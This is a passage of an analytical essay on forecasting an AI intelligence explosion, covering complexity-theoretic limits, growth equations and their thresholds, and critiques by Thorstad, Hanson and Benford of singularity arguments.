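We can also learn something about a superintelligence's results by working out what no system could do. Nielsen suggested this in the 1998 discussion, using physics and computational complexity, the theory of how much computing work a problem requires. He pointed out that in 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They needed only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover a limit on a technology long before anyone knows how to build it, though they took half a century to notice this one.

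Nielsen's example from complexity was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what an enormous logic circuit outputs from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm solves this efficiently in every case. But Nielsen admitted that most of the important questions were open, above all whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts believe they cannot, but nobody has proved it.

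Forecasters who reason from limits need to distinguish proved limits from conjectured ones. A proved limit applies to every algorithm of the specified kind, including those that no human will ever think of, so it holds for a superintelligence's unknown outputs too. The evidence for a conjectured limit is often just that nobody has found a way past it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier explaining why he believed several such conjectures. His first reason each time was that many people had tried and failed to break them, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. This is especially weak evidence about a superintelligence because it is a record of human failures.

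### A conjectured limit that fell

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjectured limit on solving 3-SAT, a problem in computer science. Suppose you are planning a dinner and have n yes-or-no choices to make, such as whether to invite Ann and whether to serve fish. You also have a list of rules, each with three conditions, such as "invite Ann, or don't invite Bob, or serve fish". You satisfy a rule by meeting at least one of its conditions. The problem is to determine whether you can satisfy all the rules at once.

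Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n attempts. For ten choices that is 1,024, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods existed, but their worst-case running time still grew like 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. If c is 0.1, every ten extra choices double the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, though c might be very small.

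OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic soon released its own refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, whose exponent, apart from constant factors, is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n). This multiplier replaces c and shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be a lower limit. It shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536, about 0.66 when n is 2^100, and about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

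Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the choices and rules of the dinner). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm offers no advantage on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

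A forecaster who said in 2025 that even a superintelligence could not solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time would have been proved wrong within two years. One who said that AI would not soon make enormous, difficult 3-SAT puzzles easy would not have been proved wrong in October. The predictions sound alike, but the first is about how solving time grows as the puzzle size n goes to infinity, while the second is about puzzles that somebody might want to solve.

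Arguments for many other limits also relied on the hypothesis. For example, it implied that the obvious way to search a network of people for a group of a given size who all know one another is close to the best possible. That may still be true, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer supports that conclusion.

Expert opinion about limits still has some value despite the refutation. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Nobody did for ten years. Then AI refuted the strong version along with the ordinary one, and OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how closely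 fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many problems.

### A limit that turned out to be higher than expected

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the result does too, and each of its n² entries is a sum of n products. The schoolbook method therefore needs about n³ multiplications.

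In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two n-by-n matrices by cutting each into four blocks and combining them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81 multiplications. Later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It cannot be lower than 2, because the result has n² entries to fill in. Many researchers expected 2 to be the true value.

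OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, showing that the exponent cannot go lower. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. An exponent of 2.371 reduces that to about 13 million, and 2.25 to 5.6 million. The hoped-for exponent of 2 would have reduced it to one million.

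The record of past improvements didn't show that the limit was 9/4. Anyone who extended the falling curve of records down to 2 would have been wrong, as would anyone who took the long stall near 2.37 as a sign that the limit was there. The November proof established the limit without examining algorithms one by one. It shows that any algorithm that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could be used repeatedly to compress a certain kind of network below the minimum size established by another proof. Since this is impossible, no such algorithm exists for a superintelligence to find.

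Even so, the limit covers only arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other quantities, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains. Nobody has proved it for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. Gasarch reports that well-informed people expect the same limit to hold there and a proof to take a long time, but his own advice is to wait 35 days.

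He has reason to be wary. After the October result, he imagined that either someone would soon lower the exponent further, or nobody would for a while and he would start to suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. "It never occurred to me" that anyone would prove that it was, he writes. Like the people of 1900 in Deutsch's example, he had not considered what actually happened, although he was an expert and the event was only weeks away.

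The results were much easier to understand afterwards than to predict. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written up the faster method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

### Why a true limit may not slow progress

Some people have argued that complexity theory rules out a singularity. As Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, most tasks that matter become disproportionately harder as they get bigger, so even the best AI could handle only slightly bigger ones than people can. The rewards would also be only slightly bigger, so AI would make little difference to the world.

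Gwern replies that the limits usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which real tasks seldom require. For example, researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Better hardware and programming can also make one system many times faster than another, even if the same growth law applies to both. Sometimes a designer can change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that sees less well than a person can follow white lines on the floor.

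Gwern lists ways around a complexity limit, roughly from the least to the most useful in practice. The first and least useful group includes finding that the limit never existed because someone had relied on a false conjecture. Szeider's calculation fits that ranking well.

A limit can also be true and still mislead. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, wrote that if P does not equal NP, robots that overtake us will, like us, have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. He may well be right, since OpenAI's AI failed on more than 90 percent of its problems, and a general-purpose method would not fail so often. But machines solved hundreds of open problems without such a method, so anyone who concluded that they would leave mathematics much as it was would have been badly wrong. Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world that has most of the benefits of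 P = NP without its being true, and he thinks we are running out of practical problems that would still need P = NP.

Limits are even less useful for predicting speed. Most of the computing in AI training goes into multiplying matrices, but a floor of 2.25 on the exponent doesn't slow that training, because engineers mostly use methods close to the schoolbook one. The methods with the lowest exponents have such large overheads that they would be faster only on impractically large matrices. As Maier notes, the new result leaves practical computing unchanged. Engineers can still make training faster with better chips, better programs and different model designs, and knowing the floor doesn't help a forecaster estimate how quickly they will do it.

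## Writing out the growth equation and finding its threshold

To estimate how fast research will go, a forecaster has to assume something about how the pace of progress depends on the progress already made. Every singularity argument makes such an assumption, often only in words. Writing it as an equation shows which number the conclusion depends on and how much a small change in that number would matter.

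### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as a sequence of AI systems, each of which designs the next. Suppose the first system to exceed human intelligence is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If every later system is also at least 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible mark for superintelligence, which the sequence would reach in 49 generations at 10 percent per generation.

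To keep the gains from shrinking, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis, regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and describes three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, as in the earlier example of machines whose gains halve each time.

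A simple way to put numbers on this is a loop in which each gain is c times the last. If the first gain is 1, the total after n rounds is

1 + c + c² + … + c^(n−1) = (c^n − 1) / (c − 1)

for any c other than 1. After 10 rounds, c = 0.99 gives a total of about 9.6 and c = 1.01 gives about 10.5. Anyone measuring progress roughly would have trouble telling these apart. After 500 rounds the totals are about 99 and 14,400. The first can never pass 100, and the second has no ceiling. The conclusion depends on c, and the threshold is 1.

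A 2 percent difference in c decides the outcome only after hundreds of rounds, and a forecast may not need that many, so the small-factor objection may be weaker than it looks. Chalmers points out that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he mentions 100 as an example.

Intelligence can reach 100 times the human level even if the thesis is false from the start. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is 0.99 times the one before. Returns diminish in every generation, but intelligence still passes 100 times the human level after 65 generations, compared with 49 if gains stay constant, and levels off at about 17,000 times. If each gain is instead half the one before, the total gain levels off at 21 percent. So a critic who says that returns will diminish also has to say how quickly.

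The value of c also depends on the units. A steady gain of 10 percent means c = 1.1 if you count units of intelligence, but c = 1 if you count percentages. Chalmers concedes that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled, perhaps by taking a logarithm, so that the argument fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence reasonably well.

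The loop also leaves out time. Chalmers treats speed as a separate route and as a fallback. Even if returns diminish, he says, a limited increase in intelligence together with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. But to forecast a date, we need an equation that includes time.

### Solving the growth equation

Let A be some measure of AI capability and t the time in years. The standard equation is

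dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, k sets the general pace and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year however capable the systems are. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If p is 1.1, doubling A multiplies the speed by about 2.14.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. If A starts at 1 and p is not exactly 1, this gives

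A = (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is above 1, the quantity in the large bracket starts at 1 and shrinks. It reaches zero at t = 1/((p − 1)k), and A becomes infinite at that date, which is the finite-time singularity. When p is below 1, the bracket and A both grow forever, but A is finite on every date. When p is 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt).

With k = 0.5 a year, three values of p give these results:

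| Growth exponent p | A after 2 years | after 10 years | after 19 years | after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 150 | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,000 | 10^13 | infinite |

The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. At p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. At p = 1.1, the first takes 1.34 years and each later one takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 20 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. At p = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before.

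The singularity's date is very sensitive to how far p lies above 1. With the same k, it comes in year 10 if p is 1.2 and in year 200 if p is 1.01. This limits the small-factor objection, because close to the threshold a tiny factor determines whether the curve ever becomes infinite but makes only a modest difference over the next two decades. For example, p = 1.01 leads to a singularity and p = 0.99 does not, but after 19 years A is about 21,600 in the first case and 8,700 in the second. The critic needs a bigger difference in p, like the one between 0.9 and 1.1, to change those two decades drastically.

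Sandberg describes how the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen tried to settle p by ruling out the alternatives. They argued that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, and that, traced backwards, it should reach zero only in the infinite past. The first condition excludes p above 1 and the second excludes p below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that we don't have to believe an equation holds for all time. A model with a singularity can fit present and near-future growth well and stop applying before the singularity.

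Most people who use these models seem to take the same view. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite on a particular date. A forecaster who chooses a p above 1 is claiming that growth will keep accelerating over some range, perhaps a very large one.

### What determines the exponent

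Nothing so far explains why p should have any particular value. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson examined an assumption he thought some people were making. They imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter. Each improvement is equally hard, but the engineer finishes it sooner than the last because it is now smarter. If the first improvement takes a month, the second takes a month divided by 1.01, the third a month divided by 1.01², and so on. Infinitely many improvements take a total of 101 months, a little over eight years. In the growth equation this is p = 2, because the percentage growth rate is proportional to A.

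Hanson replied that the task may get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. If each 1 percent improvement makes the next one 1 percent harder to find, the extra intelligence just offsets the added difficulty, so every improvement takes a month and growth is exponential. If each improvement makes the next one 2 percent harder, progress slows.

Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace for a century, although each generation had learned better ways to think and teach. Computers had likewise made engineers far more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This is good evidence that the tasks got harder. It is weaker evidence about machines that do all the research, because better computers took over only part of the engineers' work, and doubling the computers' power did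 not double the number of engineers.

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that contains both of the effects Hanson was weighing. In a slightly simplified notation it is

dA/dt = aL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

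With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real economies to a growing population.

AI could provide a different source of researchers. Ord describes a recent version of the model in which A is the computational efficiency of AI systems that do research as well as people. A fixed stock of computers, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A, because doubling the efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many. Putting CA in place of L gives

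dA/dt = a(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = aC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since C doesn't change, aC^λ is just a constant and can serve as k. That leaves

p = 1 + λ − β

So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the returns ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency enlarges the workforce enough to multiply its progress by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides that progress by 2^β. The self-improving engineer whose task never gets harder is the case λ = 1 and β = 0. The exponents in the table use λ = 0.6. A β of 0.5 then gives p = 1.1 and r = 1.2, and a β of 0.7 gives p = 0.9 and r of about 0.86. These values are illustrative, and estimating the real ones requires data on past research.

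This models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord suggests treating it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Modelling only the number of researchers avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, which may be one reason economists like this approach. Sandberg found few models of an explosion in intelligence itself, and thought that building one might require understanding superhuman minds, or at least finding bounds on how fast they could improve.

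### Whether copies count as researchers

The step from L to CA assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research labour. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make a similar assumption in a paper defending singularity forecasts. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper in a forum post, *Rebooting the Singularity*, a commenter challenged this assumption, arguing that each human researcher brings new ideas and a different background, whereas copies of an AI are identical.

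Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a leading AI company could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher there, instead of hiring more engineers. The copies would start out with the same ideas, but people can retrain and think of new ones. With ordinary hiring, new hires tend to be less good once the company has hired the best people available. The commenter granted that a few Avas would be nearly as useful as Kirk-Giannini claimed but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

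Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A^0.8 instead of A, because additional copies add less and less. Then λ is multiplied by 0.8, and p becomes 1 + 0.8λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p drops from 1.1 to 0.98. A critic can therefore point to these diminishing returns, which nobody has measured well, as a specific factor that could move growth across the threshold. A forecaster who believes λ is far above β would have much less reason to worry about them.

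The same threshold appears in models with quite different assumptions. In Sandberg's account of a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, machines join the community of computer scientists, and the larger community brings down the price of computing faster. Once the community is large, its growth is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so p is about 2. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the singularity arrives less than five years after machines reach near-human ability. Spending a hundredth as much money on AI lengthens that delay to just over 21 years. Because p is so far above 1, the model still predicts a singularity if the budget estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, though at a different date.

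Sandberg concluded from many such models that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, but he added that the real issue is whether models that closely match reality behave this way.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

So far the right side of the equation has been a power of A. Economists use powers because they are convenient, and nobody has shown that AI progress must follow one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) and asks when A becomes infinite.

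The time needed to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at t*; otherwise, A stays finite at every date. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, so that growth never stalls.

For powers of A, the total is finite whenever p is above 1. This makes it tempting to assume that all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but Ord gives a counterexample:

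dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. With time in years and natural logarithms, log A grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 years. Doubling log A means squaring A, so if A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after 0.69 years, 10,000 after another 0.69, and 100 million after another. Every squaring takes the same time, and no finite number of them makes A infinite, so there is no singularity. If growth is instead A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite and A becomes infinite by the end of it.

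The absence of a singularity wouldn't make this growth mild. Within seven years, A would be a number with more than a thousand digits.

Sandberg reports that Hans Moravec had already found that one logarithm gives a double exponential and a squared logarithm gives a true singularity. Kurzweil, in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, suggested that a single logarithm might come from networks, whose value to each user may grow with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value would then grow as the number of users times its logarithm. Ord offers a similar explanation, in which AI researchers benefit slightly from one another's work.

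Ord thinks growth of this kind is a narrow possibility in continuous models, because ideas getting harder to find could easily push the curve back below it. He thinks it is much more likely in models that include generation time, the time each round of improvement takes.

Forecasters cannot establish whether growth will blow up by measuring f(A) over a finite range, because the total time t* depends on f(A) at every level, including levels that no AI system has reached.

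For example, suppose AI progress really follows A log A, and researchers measure the growth exponent when A is around 22,000. The local exponent of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, so they would measure 1.1. That is the same value that produced a singularity in the table, so they would predict a singularity even though A log A growth never reaches one.

Or suppose that p is 1.1 while A rises from 1 to 1,000, which takes about ten years with k = 0.5. Then p falls to 0.9, with no sudden jump in the speed of growth. The data from the first ten years fit a singularity in year 20 perfectly, but A is only about a million in that year. A forecast can also miss a singularity if p starts below 1 and later rises above it.

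Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling. A rising growth rate is not enough to produce a singularity. If AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite in every month.

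### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He doubts that accelerating growth will then continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, improbable at the outset, and argues that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence to overcome that.

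One example he criticises comes from Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that relatively small differences in design capacity, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average human, seem to lead to large differences in what people design, such as the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two criticisms of this. First, the example is local, since it samples a single point at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Second, it confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines he designed could design anything themselves.

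Both criticisms succeed. Chalmers needs a relation that holds over dozens of generations, but the Turing example gives at most one measurement, in units nobody has specified. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case for the proportionality thesis, and this example adds very little to that case, though the thesis may still be true.

Ord's result supports Thorstad's complaint about local evidence, but the complaint applies to critics' evidence too. Thorstad's own evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from particular periods of human research. For instance, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. If early computing is too local to show that growth will keep accelerating through levels nobody has reached, the history of drug research is also too local to rule it out.

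Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true of β alone, but in the research model the workforce compounds too. The outcome depends on which compounds faster, so p can be above 1 even when research productivity is declining.

His criticism of Bostrom's later work shows how much depends on this comparison. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as optimization power (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (how much of that effort a unit of improvement takes). He supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which implies that recalcitrance fell in proportion to 1/A. Once AI does the designing, effort rises in proportion to A, so the rate of improvement is proportional to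 A divided by 1/A, or A². This gives p = 2, and in Bostrom's example intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He concludes that, after this and another correction, Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

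The eighteenfold increase is a smaller obstacle to a singularity than it seems. With a doubling every two years, that period contains about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14 percent more effort than the one before. A research workforce that doubled every time hardware did would grow much faster than that. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his other correction, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

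As evidence, he notes that the best chips grew from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings and in several scientific tasks.

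Ord gives a good reply to the chess evidence. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Steady growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in odds, and it is unclear which scale is right for intelligence. The research model also doesn't need such a scale, because it needs only the number of researchers of a given ability that the computers can run. Thorstad's doubt is then about whether more of these researchers would produce proportionately more research, which is the same as the dispute about Ava.

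Two of Thorstad's other reasons concern how long fast growth could last. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Physical resources may also run short. In the growth equation, these limits would act as damping terms that are negligible at first but become important later, so a p measured today might not reflect them.

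Whether the singularity claim is extraordinary depends partly on how someone states it. It sounds extraordinary to say that AI will become thousands of times more capable within a few years, but in the research model this can follow from the more ordinary-sounding claim that λ is somewhat larger than β. The claim that λ would stay larger than β while AI improved by many orders of magnitude is the one that needs unusually strong support.

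Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply partly by defending a weaker claim. In the abstract of *Rebooting the Singularity*, they distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety, while the arguments for it are considerably stronger and the objections less compelling. Ord reaches a similar view about the danger. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the curve would keep its old shape and p would not have to exceed 1, but each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

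## Looking for a small neglected term that stops the growth

When the growth exponent is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Physicists tend to distrust an equation that does this because, in their experience, it leaves something out. The missing part may be a damping term that is still too small to show in the data. World population growth, for example, accelerated but then slowed.

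### Why physicists distrust infinities

Benford gave the shortest version of this criticism in his 1998 comment on Vinge, where he said that a "resistive term" removes any singularity. He thought there was always one, because nothing works perfectly. Equipment breaks, power fails, and people who race ahead still have to protect their supplies from everyone they left behind. He was mostly thinking of a small group separating from the rest of humanity, and he gave no equation. Nielsen replied that such interruptions might be temporary, that a superintelligence might find ways around them, and that the claim needed more evidence.

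The astrophysicist Piet Hut argues more generally, in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), that predictions of technological singularities are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics. In his view, a prediction that ends in a division by zero is a sure sign that different laws will take over.

His main example is the atom. Physicists first pictured electrons circling the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. But a circling electron loses energy as radiation, so in this model it should crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. As the distance between them shrank to zero, the attraction would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms really collapse, and over the next few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

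Forecasters mostly accept this point about infinity. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wrote that an infinity like the one in his model usually means that the equations stop being valid near that point. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, including machines, would grow at least a hundredfold first. Chalmers also accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thinks human brains are probably far from the physical limits.

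Hut's second example helps the forecasters more than it helps him. General relativity predicts a point of infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and physicists again expect a better theory to remove it. But black holes exist, so general relativity was right about the collapse, and physicists expect it to fail only at the centre. The planetary model of the atom, by contrast, failed from the start, because the electrons in an ordinary atom don't spiral inwards. A predicted infinity therefore shows that an equation fails somewhere, but not whether it fails at once or only after most of its predictions have come true.

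Hut also warns against extending an exponential such as Moore's law beyond the range where it is valid. This is good advice, but it is a separate argument, because an exponential is finite on every date and so never leads to division by zero.

### How large the term is and when it takes over

Suppose that A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in decades. The solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after ten years. Now add a damping term:

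dA/dt = A² − εA³

The new term reduces the growth by a fraction εA, so growth stops when A reaches 1/ε. If ε is 10^−6, the reduction is one part in a million at the start and still only 0.1 percent when A is 1,000. Growth ends at a million. Solving the equation gives the time at which A reaches any lower level:

t = 1 − 1/A + ε ln[A(1 − ε)/(1 − εA)]

The value reaches half a million when t is about 1.000012, roughly an hour after the uncorrected equation reaches infinity. A forecaster who ignored the damping term would wrongly predict infinity, but would predict the rise to half a million almost to the hour.

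If ε is 0.1, A stops growing at 10. It reaches 5 after 10.2 years and 9 after 13.3 years, so a forecaster who ignored the term would be badly wrong to expect A to be in the thousands by then.

The size of the term today is not enough to predict its effect, because it also matters how fast the term grows. Three of the equations below start with the same 10 percent reduction:

| Right side of the equation | Reduction at the start | Result |
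|---|---|---|
| A² | none | infinite after 10 years |
| 0.9A² | 10% | infinite after 11.1 years |
| A² − 0.1A | 10% | infinite after 10.5 years |
| A² − 0.1A³ | 10% | levels off at 10 |
| A² − 0.000001A³ | 0.0001% | half a million after 10 years, levels off at a million |

The second row fits Benford's glitches if breakdowns stop work a tenth of the time, however capable the machines are. The singularity then comes about a year late. In the third row, the drag is proportional to A, and the feedback outgrows it. Only the A³ terms grow faster than the feedback and eventually stop the growth.

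So Benford's claim isn't true of every resistive term. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows more generally that small changes to the growth function usually leave a singularity in place unless they push growth to zero or below at some point. A critic who relies on breakdowns has to explain why breakdowns would take up a growing share of the time as machines improve. One possible reason is that larger and more complicated systems can be harder to keep working, but Benford didn't give a reason.

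### A small brake and a small trigger

Maxwell's singular points are a different kind of small factor. In his 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, he calls a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference to its later state within a finite time. We never know the present state perfectly, so we can't predict what such a system will do.

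In all his examples, something small releases stored energy. A tiny spark can start a forest fire because the trees supply the energy, but putting the fire out takes more water the bigger it has grown. Similarly, a factor that stops growth has to be as strong as whatever drives it. In the example with a ceiling of a million, the damping term starts at one millionth of the feedback term, and both equal 10^12 at the ceiling. So a critic who says that some factor too small to notice could stop an explosion has to mean a factor that is small *now* but will be enormous by the time it stops the growth.

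Solomonoff's model contains a real trigger. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 when the machines first match the humans. His equation is

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where R measures how much people spend on more machines and a is a constant. If R is zero, c stays at 1 forever. If R is even slightly above zero, c becomes infinite in finite time. A community with no budget is like Maxwell's balanced rock, although a smaller push means a longer wait.

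Maxwell wrote that singular points are isolated and make up no appreciable part of the course of our lives, so he did not think they make everything unpredictable. In certain crystals, for instance, slightly turning a ray of light greatly changes the direction in which it comes out only if the ray is near one of two directions. He thought people could often predict human conduct, especially that of crowds. But he also thought unstable cases become much more common as the number of variables increases. This gives a critic some support, because AI research has very many variables.

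Whether a small difference matters also depends on what someone is forecasting. Suppose that A follows dA/dt = A², with t in decades, and starts at 1.01 instead of 1. The singularity then comes after about 9.90 years instead of 10. But after 9.9 years, A is 100 in the original case and 10,100 in the new one. The small difference barely changes the date of the singularity, but it makes forecasts of how capable the machines will be on a particular day close to that date hopeless.

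Maxwell mentions gun-cotton, an explosive that sometimes goes off by itself. Chemists looked for a kind that had never exploded in long trials, even with slight irregularities in how people made and stored it, rather than trying to predict when an explosion would happen. Forecasters can do much the same by varying all their inputs and keeping only the conclusions that hold every time.

### Growth that happens in steps

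The damping terms so far depend on the size of A. Ord describes a brake that depends instead on generation time, the time one pass of the self-improvement loop takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately helping to produce the next, but real feedback takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from the speaker that plays its sound, the volume builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. When AI systems design and train their successors, one step may take months.

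Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive passes take, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvements they add. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
2. ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

To prove this, suppose first that the times have no finite total. Then only finitely many passes fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the times do have a finite total, infinitely many passes fit within it, and by the second condition their combined gains exceed every finite level. Gains that keep halving would fail the second condition.

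A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total slowly grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 1.64 years, so a singularity is possible. If generation times shrink too slowly, no improvement in what each generation achieves can make up for it.

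Ord compares two processes to show how sharp this threshold is. In the first, pass n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, pass n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If both start at A = 1, then after four passes, a little over two years, A has 620 digits in the first process. In the second, A is about 3.1 and the singularity is still about a century away. During the first few years, the process without a singularity would look far more explosive.

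### What a floor does to Solomonoff's series

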